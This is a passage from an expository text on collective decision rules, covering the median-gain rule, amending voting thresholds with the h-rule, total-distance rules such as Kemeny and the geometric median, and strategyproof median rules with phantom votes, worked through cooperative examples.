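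This is a good reason to choose by some score, but not specifically by the median gain. The average gain is also an objective function, and Shapiro and Talmon offer it as an option for communities that care about the total. Hart and Moore's own results show that following the median can be inefficient. *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (1998) compares a firm run by an outside owner with a non-profit cooperative whose members have one vote each. Under perfect competition, the outside owner achieves the efficient outcome and the cooperative typically does not, partly because "the median voter's preferences may not reflect average preferences". The cooperative does better if all its members rank the options the same way, since they then vote unanimously for the efficient outcome, while an outside owner tends to serve the marginal customer. In their 1996 paper, Hart and Moore likewise found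 that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as their members' interests become more skewed.

The idea of a median worker is also problematic when the outcomes do not lie on a line. In the triangle ABC, the second-largest gain from a proposal on BC belongs to the member at C if the proposal is near B, and to the member at B if it is near C. The group therefore maximises the median gain rather than any particular member's utility. This objective also changes whenever the group adopts a proposal, because gains are then measured from the new status quo. An economist could still build a model on the median gain, but it would be more complicated than one with a fixed representative member.

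Another argument for the rule is that it resists outliers. If the member who wants a 10% commission asked for 0% instead, an 18% commission would still score 2 points and the cooperative would still adopt it. The average of the five ideal rates, however, would fall from 18% to 16%. In general, changing one vote cannot move a proposal's score beyond the next gain above or below it in the ordered list.

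This protection has limits. For 18%, the ordered gains are 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the score can drop from 2 to −2 if one of the three supporters changes their mind. Some of the protection also comes from using plain distance, which would limit an extreme member's influence even if the group added up the gains. The argument is strongest against averaging the votes themselves or using squared distances.

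Shapiro and Talmon also value having one rule for every kind of decision. When a group elects an officer to a vacant post, a member gains 1 from their favourite candidate and 0 from anyone else. The rule then elects the candidate with the most votes, if that candidate has at least k votes. If two members out of five want Alice, two want Bob and one wants Carol, the post stays vacant. For rankings and texts, only the distance used to calculate the gains changes.

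The rule is also quick to compute. Each member casts one vote and makes at most one further proposal, so a group of n has at most 2n proposals in a round, and the cooperative has to calculate at most 50 gains. Finding the best compromise among all possible rankings or texts can take an impractical amount of computation. The rule is faster because it considers only the proposals that members submit, and ranking these by average gain would be just as fast.

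Using a single gain as the score can discard useful information. In one of Shapiro and Talmon's examples, five members elect a board of three when no board is in place. Two members want {a, b, c}, and the other three want {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} and {a, b, d} respectively. Each of these boards is worth 3 to a member who proposed it and 1 to everybody else. With k = 3, all four boards score 1, even though {a, b, c} has twice as many first choices as any other, so the result depends on the tie-break.

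### Changing the threshold

A group that can amend all its rules also needs a way to amend the threshold. If a simple majority can do so, a higher threshold gives little protection. Three fifths of the voters could get around a two-thirds requirement by first lowering it to three fifths, as the conference poster *How to Amend a Constitution* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2021) points out. The extended abstract of the same work, *How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021), compares this to the "nuclear option" in the US Senate, where a majority changed the voting rule because it could not win under the existing one.

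Their solution starts from *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020), which considers a new community that has no voting rule and so cannot vote to choose one. Its members are instead asked to agree on general principles, such as that all votes should count equally, that extra approval should never defeat a proposal, and that the group should never accept two proposals that no member could approve together. These principles lead to simple majority or a higher threshold. A further principle, that the group should begin with the least demanding rule, selects simple majority.

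For later changes to the threshold, they add **posterior consistency**, which requires a change to have enough support to pass under both the old threshold and the new one. They describe it as an "anti-hypocrisy" axiom because it prevents a group from imposing a requirement that its own decision would fail.

Shapiro and Talmon use the resulting procedure, the **h-rule**, to amend σ. Each member names a preferred threshold.

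- The group raises σ to the highest new value σ′ for which at least a share σ′ of the members named σ′ or more.
- If a share σ of the members, enough under the current rule, want a lower threshold, the group lowers σ to the smallest value σ′ for which that many members named σ′ or less.
- Otherwise σ stays the same.

The name comes from the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In both cases, the level has to match the number of items that reach it.

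Suppose the cooperative's current threshold is 1/2 and its members name 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 3/4. Raising the threshold to 2/3 requires two thirds of the five members, which rounds up to four, but only three want a threshold that high. Raising it to 3/5 requires only three members, and these three all named higher values, so the new threshold is 3/5, even though no member named it.

In the example, the cooperative needs three supporters both before and after the change, because three fifths of five is three and half of five rounds up to three. The change would make a difference only if the cooperative gained a sixth member, when k would be 4 instead of 3. Shapiro and Talmon also say that the cooperative needs two thirds of its members to amend its constitution. Three out of five is less than that, so the change can pass only if the h-rule replaces this requirement. In the 2020 paper, a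 proposal needs strictly more than the stated share, so three of the five members could not have introduced a threshold of 3/5.

The h-rule differs from the median-gain rule, even though thresholds are points on a line. With k = 3, the median-gain rule would raise the threshold to 2/3, the median of the five votes, and with k = 4 it would leave it at 1/2. The h-rule gives 3/5 even though a majority of the members would prefer 2/3. Abramowitz and colleagues accept this result because they want each increase to be justified by the rule in force when the group makes it. So the claim to have one rule for every decision has at least one exception.

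The result can also depend on the starting point. If the cooperative had begun with a threshold of 4/5 and its members had cast the same votes, the four votes for 2/3 or less would have been enough to lower the threshold to 2/3, where it would have stayed. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that every threshold from h up to the median vote is stable, which in the cooperative means every threshold from 3/5 to 2/3.

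Abramowitz and colleagues call a constitutional change a revolution if it has enough support under the new rule but not under the old one. The US Constitution is close to a real example. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that it needed the approval of only nine of the thirteen states. The Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, required every state to agree to an amendment.

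## Choosing by total distance or by the largest distance

Under the median-gain rule, a proposal's score is the gain of one member, the k-th in order. A group may prefer a rule that uses everybody's distance. Bulteau and colleagues study a family of such rules, one for each number p ≥ 1. The rule chooses the outcome x that minimises

d(x, v₁)ᵖ + d(x, v₂)ᵖ + … + d(x, vₙ)ᵖ.

When p = 1, this sum is the total distance. When p = 2, it is the total squared distance, and in Euclidean space the outcome is the mean of the ideal points. As p grows, the largest distance dominates the sum, and for p = ∞ the rule minimises the largest distance.

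In Euclidean space, one can picture each member pulling the outcome towards their ideal point. The sum is smallest where the pulls cancel, and a member at distance d pulls with a strength proportional to dᵖ⁻¹. When p = 1, all members pull equally hard, whatever their distance. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call this "one voter, one vote with a unit force". When p = 2, a member twice as far away pulls twice as hard, and for larger p the most distant members matter even more.

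An example from Bulteau and colleagues shows how much the collective choice depends on p. They compare two groups, each with 101 members, choosing a number between −1 and 1. In the first group, 100 members want 0 and one wants 1. In the second, 51 want 1 and 50 want −1.

| p | One member against 100 | 51 members against 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
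| ∞ | 0.5 | 0 |

For p > 1, the outcome in the first group is 1/(1 + 100^(1/(p−1))), so at p = 3 a single member moves the outcome one eleventh of the way towards their own position, against a hundred others. At p = ∞, that member counts for as much as the hundred together. The second group shows the opposite problem, because total distance gives the larger camp everything it wants. If one member changed sides, the outcome would jump from 1 to −1. Raising p slightly above 1 brings the outcome close to the middle.

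### Total welfare and the worst-off member

The argument for p = 1 is that it maximises the members' total gain, and so their average gain, because their total distance to the status quo is the same for every proposal. A group should use this rule if it accepts distance as a common measure of welfare and cares only about the total.

The status quo therefore determines only whether the group moves, whereas under the median-gain rule it also affects where the group moves. However, the status quo has almost no protection. The group keeps it only if no other outcome has a smaller total distance, so the cooperative would abandon any commission other than 18%. Shapiro and Talmon restore some protection by requiring k members to gain even when the group ranks proposals by average gain. This requirement lets the status quo once again influence where the group moves, as the budget example below shows.

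The argument for p = ∞ is that nobody should end up too far from what they want. Bulteau and colleagues say that it protects minority rights because it takes outliers into account. This is most persuasive when great distance does serious harm. A town with one fire station may care more about the house that takes longest to reach than about the average journey. But the rule protects the member farthest from the outcome, who may not be the one who loses most from the change. In the cooperative, it cuts the commission to 17.5%, although the member at 25% was already five points from the current rate and is now 7.5 points away.

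Minimising the largest distance also makes the outcome depend on the extremes. If the member who wants 10% asked for 0% instead, the commission would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, while the total-distance rule would still give 18%. More generally, under the total-distance rule, a minority cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far from a majority whose ideal points are close together. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) study this kind of robustness without assuming a particular space in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, and the triangle inequality is enough to show why it holds. Suppose three of five members have ideal points within a distance r of a point c. Moving the outcome from c to a point at distance D adds at least D − 2r to each of their distances and reduces each of the other two by at most D. The total therefore changes by at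 least 3(D − 2r) − 2D = D − 6r, so no point more than 6r from c can have the smallest total, wherever the other two ideal points are.

Another advantage of total distance is monotonicity, which means that if a member switches their vote from v to the winning outcome w, then w still wins. The switch lowers the total at w by d(v, w), and by the triangle inequality the total at any other point falls by at most that much. This holds in every metric space, so Bulteau and colleagues are mistaken when they list monotonicity as failing for budgets at p = 1. It does fail for larger p. In the group of 101 with a single dissenter, the mean is 1/101. If the dissenter votes for 1/101 instead of 1, the mean drops to 1/10,201.

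### What the rules become in the six spaces

In all six spaces described earlier, some outcome minimises the sum, whereas a Condorcet winner often does not exist. But there may be more than one minimiser, and finding one can be hard. A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, many of which nobody knows how to solve quickly. The table is based on the results of Bulteau and colleagues.

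| Decision | Smallest total distance (p = 1) | Smallest largest distance (p = ∞) | Unique outcome? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Candidate with the most votes | All candidates tie unless the vote is unanimous | Not always | Linear in the number of votes |
| Rate | Median | Midpoint of the lowest and highest votes | Yes, except for p = 1 with an even number of votes | Linear for p = 1, 2 and ∞ |
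| Budget | Geometric median | Centre of the smallest ball that contains all the votes | Yes, except for p = 1 with an even number of votes on one line | Linear for p = 2, efficient for other p |
| Ranking | Kemeny's ranking | Ranking with the fewest swaps to its farthest vote | Not always | NP-hard for every p |
| Committee of any size | Everyone whom a majority wants | Minimax committee | For p = 1 with an odd number of votes | Linear for p = 1, NP-hard for p > 1 |
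| Text | Majority-approved sentences in Kemeny order, as an approximation | No simpler description | Not always | NP-hard for p = 1 and ∞ |

When the group elects an officer, a member's distance is 0 if their favourite wins and 1 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to a power does not change it, so for every finite p, a candidate's sum is the number of members who voted for someone else. The candidate with the most votes has the smallest sum and wins.

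On a line, the median minimises total distance because a small step to the right takes the outcome farther from everyone on its left and closer to everyone on its right, so the total falls as long as more members lie to the right than to the left. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) gives a formal version of this proof, which it describes as folklore. With an even number of votes, a whole interval of outcomes can minimise the total. If the member at 25% leaves the cooperative, every rate from 15% to 18% does so. Bulteau and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by letting p fall towards 1 from above. Here that gives 16.4%, the rate at which the product of the distances to the two lower votes equals the product of the distances to the two higher ones.

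For budgets, minimising total distance gives the **geometric median**. In Shapiro and Talmon's example, a cooperative divides its budget between marketing, infrastructure and member benefits, which currently receive a third each. The members' ideal budgets, in that order, are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

| Budget | Shares | Total distance | Largest distance | Members who gain |
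|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.138 | 0.33 | – |
| Geometric median | (0.317, 0.440, 0.243) | 1.020 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Mean | (0.340, 0.400, 0.260) | 1.030 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Smallest largest distance | (0.350, 0.400, 0.250) | 1.032 | 0.25 | 3 |

The three rules give similar budgets, and their total distances differ by little more than 1%. But only the third and fifth members gain from the geometric median. Together they gain 0.265, while the other three lose a total of 0.147. A cooperative that required three members to gain would reject this budget, even though it has the highest average gain, and could adopt the mean instead. With a different status quo, the geometric median might have passed.

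In Shapiro and Talmon's account of this example, a member proposes the geometric median and the cooperative adopts it. But the budget they give, roughly (0.34, 0.40, 0.27), is almost exactly the mean, and its shares add up to 1.01.

### Computing the geometric median

A board with weighted strings can find the geometric median of points in a plane. The board has a hole at each ideal point, and a string passes through each hole. Equal weights hang from the strings below the board, and the upper ends are tied together in a knot. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median, which is either where the equal pulls cancel or at a hole marking one member's ideal point. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the resting point is unique unless all the ideal points lie on one line.

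There is no general formula for this point. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) cites a 1988 proof by Bajaj that, in two or more dimensions, arithmetic and roots are not enough to write one down. Computers therefore approximate it, usually with a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start anywhere except at a vote, for example at the mean.
2. Give each vote a weight equal to 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
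3. Move to the weighted mean of the votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point barely moves.

*RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on pooling the scores of several AI judges, derives the weights from the balance of pulls. The pull of vote vᵢ on a point z is (vᵢ − z)/‖vᵢ − z‖, which has length 1. Setting the sum of the pulls to zero and solving for the z in the numerators gives

z = Σ (vᵢ/‖vᵢ − z‖) / Σ (1/‖vᵢ − z‖).

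The equation does not give z directly because z appears on both sides, but substituting the current point for z on the right gives the next point.

Moving to the weighted mean cannot increase the total distance. Suppose a member is at distance a from the current point and would be at distance d after a move. Since (d − a)² cannot be negative, d ≤ (d²/a + a)/2. Summed over all members, the right-hand side is never below the total distance and equals it at the current point. The weighted mean minimises this sum, so the total distance there is at most its current value. *FedReFT* (2025) gives this justification for using the method to combine updates to a machine-learning model.

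In the budget example, the vote nearest the mean is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), at a distance of 0.123, so its weight is 8.1. The farthest is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), at a distance of 0.259, so its weight is 3.9. The first step leads to (0.3337, 0.4127, 0.2536), and further steps approach (0.317, 0.440, 0.243).

The method fails if the point lands on a vote, because the weight would be 1 divided by zero. *RoPoLL* avoids this by treating any distance below a small minimum as equal to that minimum. It also cites a proof by Vardi and Zhang (2000) that a modified version converges whenever the votes are not all on one line, with the error shrinking by at least a fixed factor at each step. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) describes an alternative for very large data sets, which updates a running average instead of repeatedly going through all the points. *Geometric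 Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and Miller, 2016) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest total distance. Its running time is proportional to nd log³(1/ε) for n votes in d dimensions, so doubling the number of votes doubles the running time.

Ease of computation is therefore no reason to prefer the mean for budgets. However, a member can sometimes gain by misreporting under either rule, as a later section explains.

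### Kemeny's ranking

For rankings, the total-distance rule is **Kemeny's rule**. Suppose three members of the cooperative want the order growth, welfare, quality, and two want quality, growth, welfare. These two rankings are two swaps apart. The table gives the result for all six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| growth, welfare, quality | **4** | 8 | 2 |
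| growth, quality, welfare | 5 | **5** | **1** |
| quality, growth, welfare | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| welfare, growth, quality | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| welfare, quality, growth | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| quality, welfare, growth | 11 | 29 | 3 |

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that three members want. The other two rules choose a compromise ranking that nobody submitted but that is one swap away from each member's ranking. The rule for p = 2 is the squared Kemeny rule of Lederer, Peters and Was (2024). *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) cites their work.

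Kemeny's total can also be calculated pair by pair. All five members put growth above welfare, three put growth above quality, and three put welfare above quality. The ranking growth, welfare, quality therefore differs from no member's ranking on the first pair and from two members' rankings on each of the others, for a total of 4. When the majorities on all the pairs fit together into one order, as they do here, that order is Kemeny's ranking. When they don't, every ranking goes against at least one majority, and Kemeny's rule selects a ranking that goes against the fewest votes across all the pairs.

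Finding the best ranking is hard because reversing one pair of items can force changes to other pairs. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Bulteau and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, and later proofs that minimising the largest distance is also NP-hard.

For values of p in between, they supply their own proof, which turns any Kemeny problem into a problem with a higher p. With three votes a, b and c, it makes three separate copies of the items and gives three new voters these rankings:

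- a on the first copy, then b on the second, then c on the third
- b on the first copy, then c on the second, then a on the third
- c on the first copy, then a on the second, then b on the third

If we rank each copy in the Kemeny order for a, b and c, every new voter is at the same distance from the result, because each of them has a, b and c once. That distance is the smallest total distance in the original problem. Any ranking that is not optimal on all three copies has a larger average distance, and unequal distances can only increase the sum of p-th powers further. A fast method for any finite p above 1 would therefore also solve Kemeny's problem.

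This kind of hardness applies to the worst large cases, and real elections can be much easier. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, examined 1,070 Scottish local elections with between 3 and 14 candidates. Using integer programming, they found a ranking for each election and certified that it had the smallest total swap distance. The most common number of candidates was seven, which allows only 5,040 complete rankings.

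If a voter ranks only some of the candidates, the method treats the rest as tied for last place. When one ballot puts two candidates in order and another has them tied, that pair counts as half a disagreement. The resulting distance equals the expected number of swaps if both ballots broke their ties using the same random order, so it matches the ordinary swap distance for complete rankings. A cooperative could use it for members who have a view only on their top few priorities.

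Changing the distance can remove the hardness. Duchin and Tapp compare the number of swaps of adjacent items with the **Borda distance**, their name for half the total number of places by which the items move. Exchanging the first and last of five items takes seven swaps, but those two items move four places each and the others stay put, so the Borda distance is 4. The swap distance between two different rankings is always at least the Borda distance and less than twice it.

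With complete rankings, finding the smallest total Borda distance is an assignment problem. Each possible position for an item has a score, which is the sum of its distances from where each member placed the item. The solution assigns items to positions so that these scores have the smallest total. Cook and Seiford showed in 1978 that computers can do this quickly even for long lists. The two distances gave the same central ballot in 74.6% of the Scottish elections. Because they gave different ballots in the other quarter, ease of computation alone is not a good enough reason for a group to choose the Borda distance.

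### Committees and texts

When the committee can be any size, the total distance is a sum of separate counts, one for each candidate. Including a candidate adds 1 for every voter who did not want them, and leaving them out adds 1 for every voter who did. The group can therefore minimise the total by deciding on each candidate by majority vote. If the number of seats is fixed, they go to the candidates whom the most voters included, which is approval voting.

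Deciding on each candidate separately can produce an empty committee even when most voters want a committee of two. In an example from Bulteau and colleagues, two of five voters want no committee, and the other three want {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} respectively. Each candidate has the support of only two voters, so the rule elects nobody. The empty committee's total distance is 6, compared with 7 for any one candidate and 8 for any pair.

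Minimising the largest distance is much harder because the group can no longer treat the candidates separately. Whether adding a candidate helps depends on whose vote is currently farthest from the committee, which depends on who else is on it. If each vote is a row of ones and zeros, one digit per candidate, the task is to find the row that differs from its farthest vote in the fewest places. This is the closest string problem, which is NP-hard. Bulteau and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Chen and others that the committee problem is NP-hard for every p above 1.

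Choosing a text combines both tasks, since the group has to decide which sentences to include and in what order. Bulteau and colleagues propose that the group first choose the set of sentences as it would choose a committee, with at most one copy of each, and then rank the chosen sentences. With p = 1, the first stage is a majority vote on each sentence and the second is Kemeny's rule, which they suggest approximating.

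The order of the stages reflects their decision to count a swap as far less than an insertion or deletion. But the two-stage method does not always minimise total distance. Suppose 19 members are drafting a text from two sentences, S and T. Five want S then T, five want T then S, and nine want only T. Ten of the 19 want S, so the first stage includes both sentences. The longest draft has two sentences, so a swap counts as 1/4. Either order is 1/4 from the drafts of five members and 1 from the drafts of nine, for a total of 10.25. The text with only T is 1 from the drafts of ten members, for a total of 10.

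A swap adds only a little distance for each member, but here the sum across the group outweighs a majority of one vote. A group using the two-stage method would include S because most members want it, even though the total distance between the text and the members would be smaller without it.

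## Taking the median of the votes themselves

A group that compares gains or adds up distances relies on its members to report their ideal points truthfully, and they may have reasons not to. If the cooperative averaged its members' ideal rates, it would get 18%, and the member who wants 25% could get that rate by asking for 60%. The third view of collective choice therefore requires that no member can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule with this property is **strategyproof**. To achieve this, the group takes a median of the reported ideal points, sometimes with extra votes added.

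### Honest voting on a line

Suppose four members of the cooperative have voted for 10%, 15%, 18% and 22%, and the fifth has yet to vote. These four votes confine the median of all five to the interval from 15% to 18%, and the outcome is the point in that interval nearest to the fifth vote. A fifth vote below 15% gives 15%, a vote above 18% gives 18%, and a vote in between becomes the median itself. If the fifth member wants 25% and votes for it, the outcome is 18%, and no other vote would bring it closer to 25%.

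The same argument works for every member and every odd number of votes. When the other n − 1 votes are sorted, the interval runs between the two middle ones, and an honest vote selects the best point in it for that member. With an even number of votes, the group can decide in advance which of the two middle votes to take.

The proof assumes only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member prefers the nearer of two rates on the same side of their ideal. Without this assumption, the proof fails. For example, if the member at 22% prefers 15% to 18%, they can vote for 0% and move the median from 18% to 15%. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes more generally that median rules still produce an outcome when members can have any preferences with a single favourite, but are no longer strategyproof.

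Always taking the vote at another fixed rank, such as the second-lowest, is also strategyproof for the same reason. From 1954, the companies in the Iranian oil consortium used a version weighted by their shares. They set annual output at the highest level such that companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more.

### Phantom votes

Moulin's 1980 theorem concerns rules on a line that use only the members' ideal points and are **anonymous**, meaning that it makes no difference who cast which vote. Such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when it takes the median of the n real votes and n + 1 phantom votes, whose positions the group fixes before anyone votes. If the rule must also be efficient, so that no other outcome is better for one member and worse for none, one phantom must be at each end of the scale. These two cancel out, leaving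 n − 1 phantoms.

The table applies different phantoms to the cooperative's five votes, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

| Phantom votes | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | Ordinary median |
| Four at 0% | 10% | Always the lowest vote |
| Four at 100% | 25% | Always the highest vote |
| 16% and 17% | 17% | A phantom wins |
| 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% | 22% | Phantoms spread evenly over the scale |
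| Six at 20% | 20% | The votes make no difference |

The last rule is strategyproof but not efficient, since it would keep 20% even if all five members wanted 15%.

The phantoms are the rule's outcomes when every member votes either 0% or 100%. Suppose the outcome w is not any member's vote, and a member who voted above w votes 100% instead. The outcome cannot rise, because a member with the original ideal point could have a single-peaked preference that ranks the higher outcome above w, and would then gain by exaggerating. It cannot fall either, because a member whose ideal point is 100% would then gain by asking for less. So it stays at w. In the same way, every vote above w can move to 100% and every vote below w to 0% without changing the outcome. Because the rule is anonymous, the outcome then depends only on how many members are at each end, so w is one of n + 1 phantoms.

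Each phantom is the outcome when the members split between the two extremes in a particular way. With evenly spread phantoms, if three of the five members ask for 100% and two for 0%, the outcome is 60%. A group can design its rule by choosing the outcome for each such split.

The argument relies on preferences that are impossible if members care only about distance, such as that of a member who wants 18% but prefers 12% to 20%. Without such preferences, a few more rules are strategyproof. For example, the cooperative could adopt 20% if the median vote is above 15%, and 10% otherwise. Members whose ideal is above 15% are closer to 20%, and those whose ideal is below 15% are closer to 10%, so no one gains by misreporting. But the outcome jumps by ten points when the median vote crosses 15%, which cannot happen under a median with phantoms. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) note in *Truthful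 Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that if the outcome must vary continuously with the votes, assuming that members care only about distance adds no new rules.

### Phantoms at the status quo

On a line, the median-gain rule belongs to Moulin's family. If a proposal needs the support of k of the n voters, and k is more than half of n, the rule selects the median of the n votes and 2k − n − 1 phantom votes at the status quo.

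To see why, note that the enlarged list has 2k − 1 entries, so its median is the k-th entry from either end. There are three cases:

- If at least k votes are below the status quo s, all the phantoms are above them, and the k-th lowest entry is the k-th lowest vote.
- If at least k votes are above s, the k-th highest entry is the k-th highest vote.
- Otherwise, fewer than k votes are on each side, and the median is s.

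The median-gain rule gives the same outcome in each case.

When the cooperative requires four supporters, the formula gives 2 × 4 − 5 − 1 = 2 phantoms. With a current rate of 20%, the list is 10, 15, 18, 20, 20, 22, 25, and its median is 20%. With a current rate of 30%, the list is 10, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 30, and its median is 22%. Both match the earlier results from comparing gains. With k = 3 there are no phantoms, and the outcome is 18% for either current rate.

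The formula also measures how strongly a threshold protects the status quo. Requiring one more supporter has the same effect as adding two votes for the status quo. In a group of 100, requiring 67 supporters is equivalent to adding 33 members who always vote for the status quo.

On a line, the median-gain rule is strategyproof whenever k is more than half of n, because it is then a median with fixed phantoms, and every such median is strategyproof. Shapiro and Talmon state the result for every required share from one half upwards, but it can fail when n is even and k is exactly half of n. The formula then gives −1 phantoms, and the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose four members want 10%, 15%, 18% and 22%, the current rate is 17%, and two supporters are enough. With honest votes, 15% wins with a score of 2 against 1 for 18%. If the member who wants 18% votes for 20% instead, 20% wins with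 a score of 3, and that member gets a rate two points from their ideal rather than three.

### More than one dimension

Suppose the cooperative sets both a commission and a monthly fee. Each vote is now a point in a plane, and the **coordinate-wise median** takes the median commission and the median fee separately. For any one member, the other members' votes fix an interval on each axis, and the two intervals form a rectangle. The outcome is the point of the rectangle nearest to the member's vote, both in straight-line distance and in the sum of the absolute differences, so the member again does best by voting honestly. In higher dimensions, the rectangle becomes a box.

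This works only if a member's wishes about the fee do not depend on the commission. A freelancer who would accept a high fee only in return for a low commission may regret an honest vote on the fee if the commission turns out to be high. Allowing a wider range of preferences leaves fewer strategyproof rules. Zhou proved that if members may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategyproof rule whose possible outcomes span two or more dimensions is a dictatorship (cited in Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*).

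Border and Jordan (1983) obtained better results under more restrictive assumptions. They studied preferences that are **star-shaped**, meaning that any move straight towards the ideal point is an improvement, and **separable**, meaning that members judge each axis independently of the others. They found that if a strategyproof rule always follows a unanimous vote, it applies a separate one-dimensional rule with phantoms to each axis.

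Border and Jordan's theorem allows members to share an ideal point and still disagree about which axis matters more. Jia (2026) points out in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that a proof can treat the axes one at a time because of this variety. If members care only about straight-line distance, their preferences do not single out any axes, and a strategyproof rule might combine the coordinates in some other way. The theorem therefore does not settle this case.

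Kim and Roush (1984) showed that in the plane with straight-line distance, every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is a coordinate-wise median with phantoms. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1993) proved that a strategyproof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when its possible outcomes form a convex set, so unanimity can replace continuity as an assumption. A year earlier, they had shown that for an odd number of members, adding efficiency leaves only the ordinary coordinate-wise median, without phantoms. In the plane, the median-gain rule does not decide each axis separately, so it cannot be strategyproof.

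In three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median is no longer always efficient. If three members want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is the origin, but (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is closer to all three.

Nehring and Puppe (2007) extended the median to spaces without ordinary coordinates. In a **median space**, any three points have exactly one point that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. In a tree, this point is where the paths between the three points meet. On a grid with city-block distance, it is their coordinate-wise median. For committees, which are the corners of a hypercube, it is the committee of people who belong to at least two of the three, so the median of {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} is {A, B, C}.

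Nehring and Puppe assume a generalised form of single-peakedness, in which a member prefers x to y whenever x lies between y and that member's ideal point. They describe the strategyproof rules as votes on separate yes-or-no issues, such as whether to include each person on a committee.

Shapiro and Talmon go further and describe the median on such spaces as the only strategyproof, anonymous and efficient rule. This is false even on a line, where the rule that always chooses the lowest vote also has all three properties.

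Rankings under the swap distance are not a median space. Take these three:

- growth, welfare, quality
- welfare, quality, growth
- quality, growth, welfare

Each pair of rankings is two swaps apart and has a single ranking halfway between them, but the three halfway rankings are all different. A group could instead vote on each pair of priorities separately. Here, a majority would put growth above welfare, welfare above quality, and quality above growth, which is not a ranking. *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (2022) notes that strategyproof rules of this kind can produce such results. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) reaches a negative conclusion about strategyproof aggregation of rankings compared by swap distance.

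| Theorem | Space | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Moulin | Line | All single-peaked preferences |
| Border and Jordan | Euclidean space | Separable and star-shaped |
| Kim and Roush | Plane | Straight-line distance |
| Peters, van der Stel and Storcken | Plane | Straight-line distance |
| Nehring and Puppe | Median spaces | Single-peaked in the sense of betweenness |
| Jia | Euclidean space of any finite dimension | Straight-line distance |

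### Jia's theorems for Euclidean space

Jia extends the results for the plane to every finite dimension. The central theorem, which Jia calls rigidity, applies to groups of three or more members and to rules that meet five conditions:

- The rule is anonymous.
- It is unanimous: if all members vote for the same point, that point wins.
- It is strategyproof for members who care only about straight-line distance.
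- It is translation-equivariant: if every vote moves by the same distance in the same direction, the outcome moves with them.
- It has bounded individual influence: when the other votes are fixed, no single member can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

Every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes and selects the vote at a fixed rank on each axis, such as the third-lowest on one and the fourth-lowest on another. The rank cannot be the lowest or highest, because one extreme vote could then move the outcome without limit. Conversely, every rule of this form satisfies all five conditions. With three members, only the middle rank remains, so the rule must be a coordinate-wise median. The conditions omit continuity because Jia proves that it follows from strategyproofness and unanimity.

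The theorem does not specify the axes, and the choice of axes can change the outcome. Suppose three members vote for (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). On the usual axes, the median is (0, 0). If the group instead votes on the sum and difference of the two numbers, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees, the medians are 2 and 0, and the outcome is (1, 1). Both rules are strategyproof under straight-line distance, so whoever defines the issues has some power over the result.

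Translation equivariance excludes any rule that treats one fixed point as special. Jia's example of an excluded rule is the median of five votes and two phantoms at zero. The votes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 2, but if every vote falls by 3, the outcome falls by only 2, to 0. This is the median-gain rule with k = 4 and a status quo of zero. The rigidity theorem therefore does not cover a group that protects its status quo with a special majority, although such a group still has a strategyproof rule on a line.

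Jia shows that this protection can raise the total distance under the five-member rule to as much as 3/2 times the smallest possible, which the ordinary median on a line always achieves. Suppose three members of the cooperative want 18%, two want 19%, the current rate is 20%, and four must agree to a change. The rule gives 19%, with a total distance of 3 percentage points, instead of 18%, with a total of 2.

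In two or more dimensions, the coordinate-wise median does not always minimise total straight-line distance. Its **approximation ratio** is the largest value, over all possible votes, of its total distance divided by the minimum. Jia proves that no anonymous strategyproof rule has a smaller ratio, for any group of three or more voters and any number of dimensions. Goel and Hann-Caruthers had proved this in 2023 for an odd number of voters in the plane.

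The proof starts by supposing that some anonymous strategyproof rule does better than the coordinate-wise median, and then simplifies that rule:

1. A finite ratio implies unanimity, since the smallest total distance is zero when everyone agrees.
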